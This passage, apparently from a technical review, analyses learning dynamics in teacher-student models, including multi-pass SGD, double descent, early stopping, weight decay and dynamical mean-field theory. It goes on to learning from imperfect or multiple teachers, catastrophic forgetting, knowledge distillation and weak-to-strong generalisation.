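The matrix exponential is the series 1 + hA + h²A²/2 + …, so the function equals R at h = 0, its slope there is w·Aw*/N, and its higher derivatives are the remaining overlaps. Mathematicians call such a function a generating function. For noiseless labels it obeys

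∂R/∂t = (η/α)(T′(h) − ∂R/∂h), with T(h) = w*·e^(hA)w*/N.

T depends only on the teacher and the training inputs, and for large N it follows from the known distribution of A's eigenvalues. The extra power of A now appears as the slope of R(t; h) in h, so the equation contains no further unknowns, but it is a partial differential equation in both h and t. For a student that starts at zero, the solution at h = 0 is R(t) = 1 − T(−ηt/α).

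The error needs a second function, ε(t; h) = v·e^(hA)v/(2N), where v = w − w*. Without label noise, it obeys

∂ε/∂t = −(2η/α) ∂ε/∂h + (η²/α) T′(h) E(t),

where E is the training error. E is also the slope of ε(t; h) at h = 0, divided by α, so the pair of equations is closed. The η² term is the overshoot from the online theory. It is now proportional to the training error, because the student makes all its corrections on training examples. Sollich and Barber solved the general problem, with label noise, by a Laplace transform in time. This gave them the final error as a formula and the error at intermediate times by numerical inversion.

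*On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets in Nonlinear Networks*, a later paper by Sollich and Barber, describes the same idea more concretely. It groups the principal directions of A into blocks with nearly equal eigenvalues and tracks the overlaps within each block. For a linear student, these overlaps form a closed set. The method resembles the direction-by-direction treatment of unequal input variances, except that here the directions differ only because the training set is a random sample.

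### Slow learning and the transition at α = 1

When the learning rate η is small, the overshoot is negligible and the student follows gradient descent on the whole training set. Krogh and Hertz solved this case in 1990. The natural measure of training time is s = ηt/α, the learning rate times the number of passes through the data. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, the difference between student and teacher shrinks as e^(−as).

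What remains is to count the eigenvalues. For large N, their density is

ρ(a) = √((a₊ − a)(a − a₋)) / (2πa), with a± = (1 ± √α)²,

which statisticians call the Marchenko–Pastur law. If α is below 1, a further fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. No training input has a component along those directions, so the student's weights never change there. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call them the frozen subspace.

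With noiseless labels, the final error is ½(1 − α) for α < 1 and zero for α > 1. Krogh and Hertz describe this as a phase transition. It occurs at α = 1, where the number of equations given by the labels equals the number of unknown weights.

Learning also slows down near the transition. The slowest directions that the student learns have the eigenvalue (1 − √α)², so the relaxation time is (1 − √α)^(−2) in units of s. It is about 12 at α = 0.5, 380 at α = 0.9 and infinite at α = 1, where the error falls only as 0.2/√s. With η = 0.1, reaching an error of 0.01 at α = 1 takes about 4,000 passes. Krogh and Hertz advised collecting well over N examples, which restores exponential learning.

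Below the transition, the initial weights affect the final error because training leaves part of them unchanged. A student whose random initial weight vector has the same length as the teacher's ends with an error of 1 − α, twice that of a student that starts at zero. At α = 0.5, the randomly initialized student's final error is 0.5, the same as that of an untrained student with zero weights.

### Noisy labels and the peak

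Label noise gives the student something false to learn. In a direction with eigenvalue a, the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's weights is

u(s) = e^(−2as) + (σ²/a)(1 − e^(−as))².

The exponential e^(−2as) is the part of the teacher's weight that the student has not yet learned. The other term starts at zero and grows towards σ²/a as the student fits the noise in its training examples. Directions with small eigenvalues end up with the largest errors because the training inputs barely vary along them, so a small error in the labels can cause a large error in the weight.

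Averaging over the eigenvalues and letting s go to infinity gives the final error without weight decay:

ε = ½[(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α)] for α < 1,

ε = σ²/(2(α − 1)) for α > 1.

For σ² = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| α | Unlearned part | Fitted noise | Final error | Relaxation time (in s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 380 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 420 |
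| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.8 |

At α = 0.9 and 1.1, the fully trained student is no better than the blank one. The error is infinite at α = 1, where A has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero. On either side there is a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and Advani and Saxe identify this gap as the protection against fitting noise. With too few examples, training doesn't change the weights in directions where the inputs don't vary, so it can't fit noise there, while with many examples the inputs vary enough in every direction to average the noise out.

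More data can therefore make a fully trained student worse. With σ² = 0.1 and 1,000 weights, the error falls from 0.5 with no data to 0.27 with 684 examples, then rises to its peak at 1,000 examples and returns to 0.27 only at about 1,190. Machine-learning researchers later named this pattern double descent. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) and *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021), which both cite Advani and Saxe, use the name in their full titles.

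Double descent more often describes how the error changes with the size of the network, peaking when the number of parameters roughly matches the number of examples. The formulas here locate and explain the peak, but we cannot use them to determine whether a larger student would do better on the same task, because adding weights to the linear student also adds weights to the teacher, which makes the task harder.

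Some researchers also use the term for an error that falls twice during a single training run. Here, the error along each direction has only one minimum, at s = ln(1 + a/σ²)/a. For the total error to fall twice, groups of directions would need very different time scales, which could result from strongly unequal input variances.

### Over-training

The worst final errors take a long time to develop. At α = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the generalisation error falls from 0.5 to a minimum of 0.139 at s ≈ 6, then rises to 0.33 by s = 100 and 1.03 by s = 1,000, about twice the blank student's error. This rise can't be detected from the training error, which keeps falling, from 0.011 at s ≈ 6 to 0.002 at s = 100 and 0.0006 at s = 1,000.

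Krogh and Hertz had already found such a minimum for noisy labels in a 1992 paper. Advani and Saxe worked out the whole time course and simulated students with 300 weights at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, with σ² = 0.2. Over 20 trials, the training and generalisation errors agreed closely with the theory.

They also used the formulas to explain why networks memorise noisy labels almost as quickly as clean ones. Noise increases how much there is to fit in each direction, but not how fast the student fits it. The time needed to reach a given small training error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance.

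### Early stopping and weight decay

Stopping training when the generalization error reaches its minimum can reduce overfitting. With a well-chosen stopping time, the student learns the directions with large eigenvalues and barely changes its weights along those with small eigenvalues. This works well only if the initial weights are small, since the weights that have barely changed stay close to their starting values. Advani and Saxe find that the best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/σ², because the student benefits from fitting less noisy labels for longer.

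Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero throughout training by adding −λw to dw/ds. The final mean squared error of a weight along a direction with eigenvalue a becomes

(λ² + σ²a)/(a + λ)².

Its numerator shows the trade-off: decay biases the weight by an amount proportional to λ, while the larger denominator reduces the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ², whatever a is. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, stress this independence from the eigenvalues, which means that one setting is best for all directions at once and for any load. At λ = σ² the error is

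ε = ¼[1 − α − σ² + √((1 − α − σ²)² + 4σ²)].

This expression falls steadily as α grows, without a peak, so in this model double descent comes from training to the end without regularisation. Advani and Saxe add that no other algorithm has a lower average error when the teacher's weights and the label noise are Gaussian.

The next table compares the remedies for σ² = 0.1. Its last column gives the error after a single online pass through the same examples with the best learning-rate schedule from the earlier section.

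| α | Final error, no decay | Lowest error during training | Final error, λ = σ² | One pass only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.10 |

Early stopping comes within about 4% of the best weight decay at all four loads. The best stopping time lies between s = 4 and s = 7 in every row, even though full convergence at α = 0.9 or 1.1 takes hundreds of units of s. Advani and Saxe report a gap of at most 3% in their example with σ² = 0.2. Their error includes the noise in the test labels, so the corresponding gap in ε is slightly larger.

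Reusing examples helps most when there are enough of them. At α = 2, it cuts the error by more than half compared with a single pass. At α = 0.5, it cuts the error by only a tenth, because half of the teacher's weight directions are missing from the data, however often the student goes through it. Reusing examples carelessly can be worse than not reusing them. At α = 0.9 and 1.1, training to convergence gives a much larger error than a single pass.

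Krogh and Hertz tried weight decay on a real problem, NetTalk, in which a network learns to pronounce English words. They trained a network with a hidden layer and about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words. A decay of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 new words, but lowered the proportion of wrong phonemes by less. Decays of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave almost the same error curves, so the exact value did not matter much there.

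Noise during training can help or hurt, depending on where it is added. According to a 1992 paper, noise added to the inputs acts on average like weight decay. Noise added to the weights degrades generalisation. Below α = 1, it makes the error grow without bound unless weight decay limits the growth, because nothing else pulls the weights back along the frozen directions.

### Larger learning rates

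Everything since the generating functions has assumed a small η, which real training can rarely afford. Sollich and Barber's calculation removes this restriction. For large α and no weight decay, they find a final error of

ε∞ = (σ²/2)[1/α + η/(2 − η)].

The part proportional to 1/α comes from having a finite number of noisy examples, and the other part is the online noise floor. At α = 100 and η = 1, the noise floor is 100 times the finite-data part, so nearly all the benefit of having so many examples is lost unless η is reduced.

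With few examples (α < 1) and no weight decay, however, the final error does not depend on η. The student can fit every label exactly, including the noise. Once it has done so, each example's error is zero, so further updates leave the weights unchanged.

Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, but a large η can still add little to the final error. At η = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the final error exceeds its small-η value by less than 6% for α = 0.5, whatever the decay, and by at most 13% for α = 1. At α = 2, the increase can reach about 50%. Sollich and Barber conclude that when α is near or below 1, η can be fairly large to speed up learning.

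The stability limit on the learning rate barely depends on the load. Without weight decay, it is close to 2, as in online learning. Decay raises it to 2(1 + λ) for small α and 2(1 + λ/α) for large α, because shrinking the weights at each update counteracts their divergence. The learning rate that gives the fastest long-run convergence depends more on the load. It approaches 1, the online value, as α grows, but lies almost at the stability limit near α = 1, where slow directions dominate and larger stable steps speed up their convergence.

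To check the theory, Sollich and Barber simulated students with 50 weights, using σ² = 0.1 and a tiny weight decay. They raised the learning rate η from 0.5 to 1.95 at α = 0.7, and from 0.5 to 1.75 at α = 5. The simulated errors matched the curves for infinite N, with no significant finite-size effect. At α = 0.7, all the learning rates gave essentially the same final error, and the noise from large updates removed the over-training minimum. At α = 5, the final error rose visibly with η.

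These results also show that the online theory has limited use for a stored training set. It predicts the final error well when η is large enough for the noise floor to dominate. But a practitioner would choose η small enough to make that floor negligible, and Sollich and Barber call the infinite-data results "essentially useless" in this regime.

### A fixed training budget, online or in batches

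In practice the number of updates is limited, so Sollich and Barber also asked which constant η gives the lowest error at a given time t. For a long run the best rate has the form

η = (c₁ + c₂ ln t)/t,

with constants that depend on the load and the noise. The formula remains accurate down to fairly short times, so a few short test runs could be enough to estimate the best rate for a long one. If the weight decay stays fixed below σ², the logarithm disappears and the best η is proportional to 1/t. The product ηt is then constant, which amounts to early stopping: the student reaches its over-training minimum just as the budget runs out.

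For σ² = 0.1 and α = 1 or 2, ten updates per weight at the best learning rate η are enough to bring the error close to its optimal long-run value. A student with 1,000 weights and 2,000 examples completes these updates in five passes through the examples. Also optimising the weight decay changes the result very little. The best decay is smaller for short runs, which need large learning rates, because a smaller decay makes the error less sensitive to those rates. It rises towards σ² as runs get longer.

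Updating the weights after each example (online learning) works almost as well as first adding up the corrections from the whole set (full-batch learning). Sollich and Barber explain that online learning uses larger learning rates to make up for the noise of single-example updates, which might be expected to hurt most in short runs. When α is large, full-batch learning becomes unstable at learning rates η above 2/α, compared with 2 for online learning.

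Sollich and Barber (1998), in *Online Learning from Finite Training Sets and Robustness to Input Bias*, find that single-example updates clearly outperform full-batch learning when the inputs have a nonzero mean, while the two perform almost equally when the mean is zero. The stability limits explain this difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 components with mean 0.1, the full-batch limit falls by a factor of about 11 when α is large, but the single-example limit falls by only about 1%.

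### Limit theorems for multi-pass SGD

Generating functions solve the linear problem because A splits it into independent directions. A nonlinear student has no such directions, so two independently written papers from 2026 use a more general method, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). Physicists developed DMFT for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions between their atoms.

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces the whole network with one typical weight and one typical training example. The training examples give each of the N weights many small, partly random pushes, which together act like a Gaussian random force. Because training reuses the same examples, the force on a weight at one time is correlated with the force at earlier times.

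The weight also influences its own later updates. A change in it slightly alters the student's outputs on all the training examples, which alters the later updates of the other weights. Those weights then change the outputs again, which affects the original weight. Each contribution is tiny, but there are αN examples, so the sum does not vanish as N grows.

The theory summarises training with two kinds of function. A correlation function gives the covariance between a quantity's values at two times, and a response function gives the effect of a small perturbation at one time on the weight or output at a later time. Neither is known in advance, so a theorist can start from a guess, simulate the typical weight and example under it, recompute the functions from the results, and repeat until they stop changing. In the limit of unlimited data, no example is reused, so the response functions vanish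 and the equations reduce to those for online learning.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove that DMFT describes a continuous approximation to SGD, in which noise that accumulates continuously replaces the random choice of examples. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem for SGD itself. In its equations, a Poisson process counts how often SGD has picked a typical example. When the number of single-example updates equals the number of examples, SGD has never picked about 37% of the examples, has picked another 37% once, and has picked the rest more than once.

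The theorem holds for any fixed number of passes through the examples, in the limit of large N at fixed α. The input components must be independent with finite moments, but they need not be Gaussian. The theorem gives the limiting distribution of the student's weights and of its outputs on the training examples, from which R, Q and both errors follow.

For a linear student with squared error, the theory simplifies drastically. The errors depend only on the mean and variance of the Poisson process, which the continuous approximation shares, so both descriptions give the same error curves even at large η. Nishiyama and Imaizumi reduce them to two Volterra equations. In the notation used here, for single-example updates without weight decay,

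E(t) = E₀(t) + η² ∫₀ᵗ H₂(η(t − t′)) E(t′) dt′,

ε(t) = ε₀(t) + η² ∫₀ᵗ H₁(η(t − t′)) E(t′) dt′.

E₀ and ε₀ are the training and generalisation errors under slow learning, and H_k(τ) is the average of (a/α)^k e^(−2aτ/α) over the eigenvalues a of A. The equations have the same structure as the online Volterra equation, except that the noise now depends on the training error. One therefore solves the equation for E first and substitutes the solution into the equation for ε. Paquette and colleagues had already derived equivalent equations using random matrix theory, so for linear regression DMFT confirms known error curves by a different method.

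Letting t go to infinity in the two equations extends Sollich and Barber's large-α formula to every α above 1:

ε∞ = (σ²/2)[1/(α − 1) + (η/(2 − η))(1 − 1/α)].

At α = 2 and σ² = 0.1, raising η from near zero to 1 increases the final error from 0.05 to 0.075, matching the 50% increase that Sollich and Barber reported. At α = 10, the same change raises it from 0.0056 to 0.051. Below α = 1, E₀ tends to zero and the dependence on η disappears, as Sollich and Barber found.

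DMFT also predicts differences between SGD and its continuous approximation that the error curves don't show. Fan and Wang simulated a linear student with 10,000 weights and 8,000 examples at η = 0.8. The weights' squared length, their overlap with the teacher and the training error agreed closely between the two. But the proportion of training examples on which the student's output lay between −1 and 1 differed, as their theory predicted. When SGD picks an example, it immediately multiplies the student's error on that example by about 1 − η, here 0.2, whereas under the continuous approximation the error changes gradually.

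## Learning from imperfect, multiple or changing teachers

So far, the labels have come from the correct rule, with at most random noise added. But human annotators can share misconceptions, and a trained network that labels data for another network passes on its own mistakes. In the models below, the student therefore trains only on labels from imperfect teachers and gets no labels from the true teacher. ε still measures the student's distance from the true teacher's weights w*.

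### Several imperfect teachers

In 2006, Miyoshi and Okada solved this problem for K imperfect linear teachers, whose weight vectors b₁, …, b_K have the same length as the true teacher's, w*. Every imperfect teacher has the same overlap with the true teacher, R_B = b_k·w*/N, and any two imperfect teachers have the same overlap with each other, q = b_j·b_k/N. Miyoshi and Okada build each imperfect teacher by reversing the signs of some of the true teacher's weights. Reversing 15% of them gives R_B = 0.7 and an error of 1 − R_B = 0.30. If the reversals are independent from teacher to teacher, q = R_B² = 0.49.

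For every new input, the student receives a label from one of the teachers, either in turn or at random. R and Q no longer suffice, because the updates pull the student towards the imperfect teachers, not towards w*. The extra order parameters are the student's overlaps with those teachers, w·b_k/N. Their average, r, completes the set of equations:

dR/dt = η(R_B − R),

dr/dt = η(q̄ − r),

dQ/dt = 2η(r − Q) + η²(1 − 2r + Q + σ²).

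Here q̄ = q + (1 − q)/K is the squared length, per weight, of the average of the teachers' weights. In the steady state, R = R_B, r = q̄ and Q = q̄ + η(1 − q̄ + σ²)/(2 − η), which gives

ε∞ = ½(1 − 2R_B + q̄) + η(1 − q̄ + σ²)/(4 − 2η).

The term ½(1 − 2R_B + q̄) is the error of a student whose weights equal the average of the teachers' weights. The rest is the usual noise floor, with 1 − q̄ added to the variance of the label noise. Because 1 − q̄ is the variance of the teachers' answers around their average, their disagreements affect the student exactly as random label errors would.

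With three noiseless teachers, R_B = 0.7, q = 0.49 and a learning rate of 0.3, q̄ is 0.66. The average of the teachers has an error of 0.13, and their disagreement adds 0.03, so the student's final error is 0.16, about half of each teacher's 0.30. A blank student with 1,000 weights becomes more accurate than its teachers after about 1,850 examples.

### Why the advantage reverses

Without label noise, the formula can be rearranged as

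ε∞ = (1 − R_B) − (1 − q̄)(1 − η)/(2 − η).

The student has a lower error than its teachers only if η is below 1. At η = 1 its error equals theirs, however many teachers there are and however much they differ. Above 1, the student's error is higher than theirs, and adding more teachers increases it. The table shows the final error for R_B = 0.7 and q = 0.49.

| η | 1 teacher | 3 teachers | 10 teachers | Unlimited teachers |
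|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Miyoshi and Okada's simulations agree with the theory at five learning rates between 0.3 and 1.7. They found the reversal hard to explain in words, but suggested that short updates balance the information from different teachers, while excessive ones shake the student back and forth.

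Under the update rule, the student's new component along the current input is 1 − η times its old one plus η times the current teacher's. At η = 1, the student copies that teacher's component, including its mistakes. The student ends up combining components copied from different teachers, with the same average error as the teachers.

At η = 0.3, each new component is 70% old and 30% new, so the student blends many past answers. Starting with the most recent, the answers have weights of η, η(1 − η), η(1 − η)² and so on. These weights add up to 1, so the student keeps whatever the teachers have in common. Their squares add up to only η/(2 − η), or 0.18, so independent mistakes largely cancel. At η = 1.5, the old component has a weight of −0.5 and the squares add up to 3, so the student amplifies the teachers' disagreements.

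Averaging has two limits. Miyoshi and Okada show that with unlimited independent teachers and a very small learning rate, the student points exactly along w*. However, its length is only 0.7 of the true teacher's, because the reversed signs in 15% of the teachers' weights shrink every averaged weight by 30%. This leaves an error of 0.045, which rescaling the student's outputs would remove. Mistakes that the teachers share are a more serious limit. If q is 0.6 instead of 0.49, the student's direction stays about 25 degrees off, however many teachers it has.

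The reversal at η = 1 depends on the linear update. *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada, 2007) studies teachers and students that output only a sign. Under the Hebbian rule, which adds every input to the weights with the sign of its label, the final error does not depend on η, and adding teachers always lowers it. For the example with three teachers, the paper's formula gives a misclassification rate of 17%, compared with 25% for each teacher. Under the perceptron rule, which corrects only disagreements with the current teacher, the final error does not depend on the number of teachers or their variety. With a small η, however, the error falls below its final value before rising to it, and adding teachers or making them more varied lowers that minimum.

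### A teacher that keeps moving

A single imperfect teacher can be enough if its mistakes change over time. Miyoshi and Okada, in *Analysis of on-line learning* (2006), studied a teacher that is still learning from noisy labels. At a constant learning rate, its weights keep moving around w*. The student trains on this teacher's outputs for the same inputs.

In the simplest case, only the true teacher's outputs have label noise, and the moving teacher has a learning rate of 1. The moving teacher's error then settles at σ²/2. Solving the equations of motion shows that a student with learning rate η ends with η/(2 − η) times that error. With σ² = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the moving teacher's error is 0.05 and the student's is 0.0088. The student in effect averages many past versions of its teacher, whose errors point in different directions.

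A student trained directly on the true teacher's noisy labels at η = 0.3 has the same noise floor, 0.0088, so copying the moving teacher doesn't create information. The moving teacher performs worse because its learning rate is too high, and the student compensates with a lower one.

Miyoshi and Okada's own example adds noise to the outputs of all three networks. They report that the student outperforms the moving teacher only if the student's learning rate η is below 0.58. At η = 0.3 it starts to do so at t = 4.4, and at η = 1.2 it never does. As η approaches 0, the student's final weights approach those of the true teacher.

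Early in training, noise in the moving teacher's output makes the student's weights negatively correlated with the teacher's. When the teacher's output is too high, the student raises its own output to match it, while the teacher, which is trained on the true label, lowers its output.

### Averaging students instead of teachers

Hara and Okada reversed the arrangement: K students with different random starting weights learn from one correct teacher, and the ensemble's output is the average of theirs. All students train on the same inputs in the same order, with η = 1 and no label noise. The ensemble's error is

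ε = ½e^(−t)(1 + 1/K).

Averaging three students gives two thirds of a single student's error, and averaging an unlimited number gives half. Averaging cannot reduce the error further because none of the students has been trained on the directions that the inputs have not yet covered.

For linear networks, averaging the students' outputs is the same as averaging their weights, and the average weights follow the same update rule as a single student. Random starting weights average to zero as the number of students K grows. An infinite ensemble is therefore equivalent to one student that starts from zero, so a single student can provide the full benefit of the ensemble without training the others.

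Hara and Okada also considered three students, two of which start with identical weights. Giving each of these two a quarter of the vote and the third student half lowers the error by about 4% compared with equal votes. The best split of the vote stays constant throughout training because it depends only on how the students' starting weights overlap.

The ensemble also would not remove label noise, because all students receive the same wrong labels. Training each of the K students on separate examples would divide the noise part of the error by K, but require K times as much data. A single student with a lower learning rate could also use those extra examples.

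### Forgetting a first teacher

Suppose the labels are noise-free and a student has learned one teacher's weights, w₁, perfectly. It then trains on examples from a second teacher, w₂, whose overlap with the first is q. As the student moves towards w₂, its error on the first teacher's task rises from zero. Researchers call a large increase of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

The student's overlap with w₁ falls from 1 to q as q + (1 − q)e^(−ηt), where t counts from the switch. Its squared distance from w₂, divided by N, starts at 2(1 − q) and decays at the usual rate η(2 − η). Combining the two gives the errors on the old and the new task:

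ε₁ = (1 − q)(1 − 2e^(−ηt) + e^(−η(2 − η)t)),

ε₂ = (1 − q)e^(−η(2 − η)t).

The error on the old task ends at 1 − q. For unrelated teachers (q = 0), that is 1, twice the error of a blank student, because a blank student outputs zero while the trained student outputs the new teacher's answers, which are unrelated to the old teacher's. Label noise adds its usual floor to this error.

For a student with 1,000 weights and q = 0.5, the errors develop as follows.

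| Examples after the switch | Old task (η = 1) | New task (η = 1) | Old task (η = 0.5) | New task (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

A lower learning rate delays forgetting but does not change how much the student eventually forgets. Mixing the two tasks does change the outcome. If examples from both teachers arrive in random order, the student is again learning from several imperfect teachers. With a small η it settles halfway between w₁ and w₂, where its error on each task is (1 − q)/4, or 0.125 in this example.

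In *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021) derived the forgetting curve for a more general case, in which each task uses only part of the inputs. A fraction r of the input components is active in each task, and a fraction 2r − 1 is active in both. For inputs of variance 1, the final error on the first task is (2r − 1)(1 − q). There is no forgetting if the tasks share no inputs, because training on the second task then doesn't change the weights needed for the first. The theory agreed closely with simulations of 3,000 weights.

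They also describe an overshoot, in which the error on the old task rises above its final value and then falls back. With identical inputs, this happens when η is above 1. At η = 1.5, the error peaks at 12.5% above 1 − q. When both tasks use all the inputs, the error falls after the peak because the random sideways part of the weights, added by the large updates, decays. They interpret this fall as the student relearning some of the first task, but the student's overlap with w₁ decreases throughout.

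### When the tasks have a common solution

The forgetting in this two-teacher model is unavoidable, because no single set of weights solves both tasks. Most mathematical work on continual learning in linear models instead studies tasks that one set of weights could solve together. Each task has fewer examples than the student has weights, and the student trains on each task to convergence before starting the next. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) defines forgetting as the average loss on all tasks seen so far. It calls forgetting catastrophic for a given task ordering if the worst case over all task collections does not approach zero as training continues.

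At η = 1, one SGD update fits a single noiseless example exactly, so it completes a task that consists of one example. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) generalizes this by proving that fitting a whole task is equivalent to one SGD step on a modified objective. For tasks in random order, it bounds forgetting after k tasks by a multiple of k^(−1/4), regardless of the number of weights. It also proves that random order alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences, even if no task repeats.

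*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improves this bound to a multiple of 1/k, so halving it takes twice as many tasks instead of sixteen times as many. These bounds cover any inputs of limited size, including the worst cases, in which some directions appear only rarely or weakly in the data. In the teacher-student model with equal variances and noiseless labels, the error falls much faster, at an exponential rate.

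Whether similarity between tasks reduces forgetting depends on the network. In the linear student, forgetting falls steadily as q rises. In the experiments of *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting also grew with the number of classes that a later task did not share with the first, and in its theoretical bounds, making a task less similar never reduces forgetting. However, *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) cites several studies of deep networks in which tasks of intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting, a peak that the formula 1 − q cannot produce. A network with many hidden units could use different units for very different tasks, whereas a single linear unit has to reuse the same weights for every task.

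### Trained models with blind spots

In knowledge distillation the teacher is a trained model, and its mistakes need not be independent or change over time. It may lack something that the task requires. Suppose that 10% of the squared length of the true teacher's weights comes from a component perpendicular to the imperfect teacher's weights. A linear student that copies the imperfect teacher perfectly will then have an error of at least 0.05. More examples or a different learning rate won't help, because the missing component never affects the imperfect teacher's labels.

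Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this problem for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. In their model, all hidden units of the true teacher respond to a common feature of the input that is absent from the imperfect teacher. They compare the student's imitation error, measured against the imperfect teacher, with its true error. Strengthening the missing feature leaves the whole course of training and the imitation error exactly unchanged, while the true error rises. The difference between the two errors satisfies

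true error − imitation error = teacher's error + ⟨(truth − teacher)(teacher − student)⟩,

where the names in the brackets stand for the three outputs. If the student imitates perfectly, the last term is zero and the student inherits the teacher's whole error.

In their largest example, the true teacher has 12 hidden units and the missing feature has a strength of 0.15. The true error exceeds the imitation error by about 0.27, almost regardless of the student's size. They prove that this difference grows in proportion to the number of hidden units in the true teacher. This partly reflects their choice of scale, because the variance of the imperfect teacher's output grows in the same way.

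A falling distillation loss cannot show what the teacher lacks, whatever the details of the networks. This part of the result therefore applies to language models, and someone distilling one needs to test the student on the task itself, with answers that do not come from the teacher. The numerical results don't carry over, because Hara and Hino's networks have random inputs, a single numerical output and at most a dozen hidden units. Their students also start with no training on the task, whereas a pretrained student may already have learned what its teacher lacks.

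### Distillation in linear regression

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive conditions for successful transfer between two linear models that use different features of the same inputs. The teacher is trained by one-pass SGD on N noisy, correctly labelled examples. The student is then trained by one-pass SGD on n new inputs labelled by the teacher. Both learning rates decrease in steps.

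Their condition for harmless transfer is that the teacher's features can express every part of the truth that the student's can. If they can't express one of these parts, the student won't learn it even with unlimited data. When the condition holds, the student's error comes from its own incomplete training and from errors in the teacher's labels. The student inherits the teacher's errors in full in directions it has learned, but only a small fraction of them in directions it has barely begun to learn.

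A strong teacher can help a weaker student because the variances of the teacher's features fall more slowly, so it learns more directions from the same data. If a model's feature variances fall as k^(−a), SGD learns roughly the first N^(1/a) directions from N examples. With a million examples, that is about 10,000 directions for a = 1.5 but only 100 for a = 3. With enough labels from a teacher with a = 1.5, a student with a = 3 can still approach the teacher's accuracy.

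This advantage depends on an almost unlimited supply of teacher-labelled inputs. In one simulation, the distilled student had 500,000 of them, while the student trained directly had 2,000 original examples. The comparison is reasonable where inputs are easy to obtain and correct labels are hard to obtain, but it does not show that a teacher's label is more useful than a correct one.

Wu and colleagues also tested vision models that estimate people's ages from photographs, training only a final linear layer in the students. Distillation improved the students, and the gain was larger when the student's spectrum fell more steeply than the teacher's. They report no experiments with language models, but rely on earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning such models is approximately regression on fixed features. To the extent that this holds, their analysis could describe light fine-tuning. It does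 not cover pretraining or fine-tuning that changes the features.

### A strong student of a weak teacher

A student can also outperform a weaker model that labels its data. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation, and it interests alignment researchers because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The linear theories attribute it to the order in which the student learns.

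Consider a student with 1,000 weights whose inputs have variance 5 in 100 directions and 5/9 in the other 900, so each group carries half of the total variance. The true weights are zero in the 900 weak directions. A teacher trained on noisy labels has a mean squared weight error of 0.1 in every direction, which gives it an error of 0.05. The student copies this teacher in very small steps, starting with all its weights at zero.

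At ηt = 1, the student has learned more than 99% of the teacher's weights in the strong directions but only 43% in the weak ones, where the teacher's weights are pure error. The student's error is about 0.029, two fifths lower than the teacher's. If training continues, the student learns the rest of the teacher's wrong weights and its error rises to the teacher's level of 0.05.

Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if both models can express the task completely and the truth lies in a limited number of strong directions. The student must also keep ignoring the weak directions, for example by using a smaller step size when it has more data. If training stops at the best point and the teacher gets a growing number of correct labels, the student recovers nearly all of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The same mechanism lets a student outperform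 a teacher with identical features. The theorem does not cover teachers that are weak because they lack relevant features.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a teacher that is weak because it is small. Both networks use fixed random features and train only their output weights. The teacher has a limited number of hidden units but is trained perfectly on unlimited correct data. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the teacher's labels by gradient flow.

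At best, the student's error is of the order of the square of the teacher's, both measured as fractions of a blank student's error. This is because a perfectly trained teacher is the projection of the truth onto the functions it can express. If the teacher's error is 1%, the part of its output along the truth is 1% too small, which alone causes an error of 0.01%. The other 0.99% comes from spurious components in other directions. A student that learns the part along the truth but stops before learning the spurious components has an error of about 0.01%.

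Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can do better than the square in their equations. For inputs on a high-dimensional sphere and a target of a single degree of complexity, a suitable stopping time matches that square up to a constant factor. These results describe the actual networks only if the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Oliveira and Paquette assume this and support it with simulations in up to 28 dimensions.

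The student improves less on the teacher when the target is more complicated. If the target has a simple part and a small complex part, the student may need to train so long to learn the complex part that it starts copying the teacher's errors in the simple part. In one example, the student's best error is the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3 instead of 2. Early stopping removes spurious components but cannot restore missing ones, so if the complex part is beyond the teacher's capacity, the student's error is at best a constant factor smaller than the teacher's, even when the teacher's error is already small.

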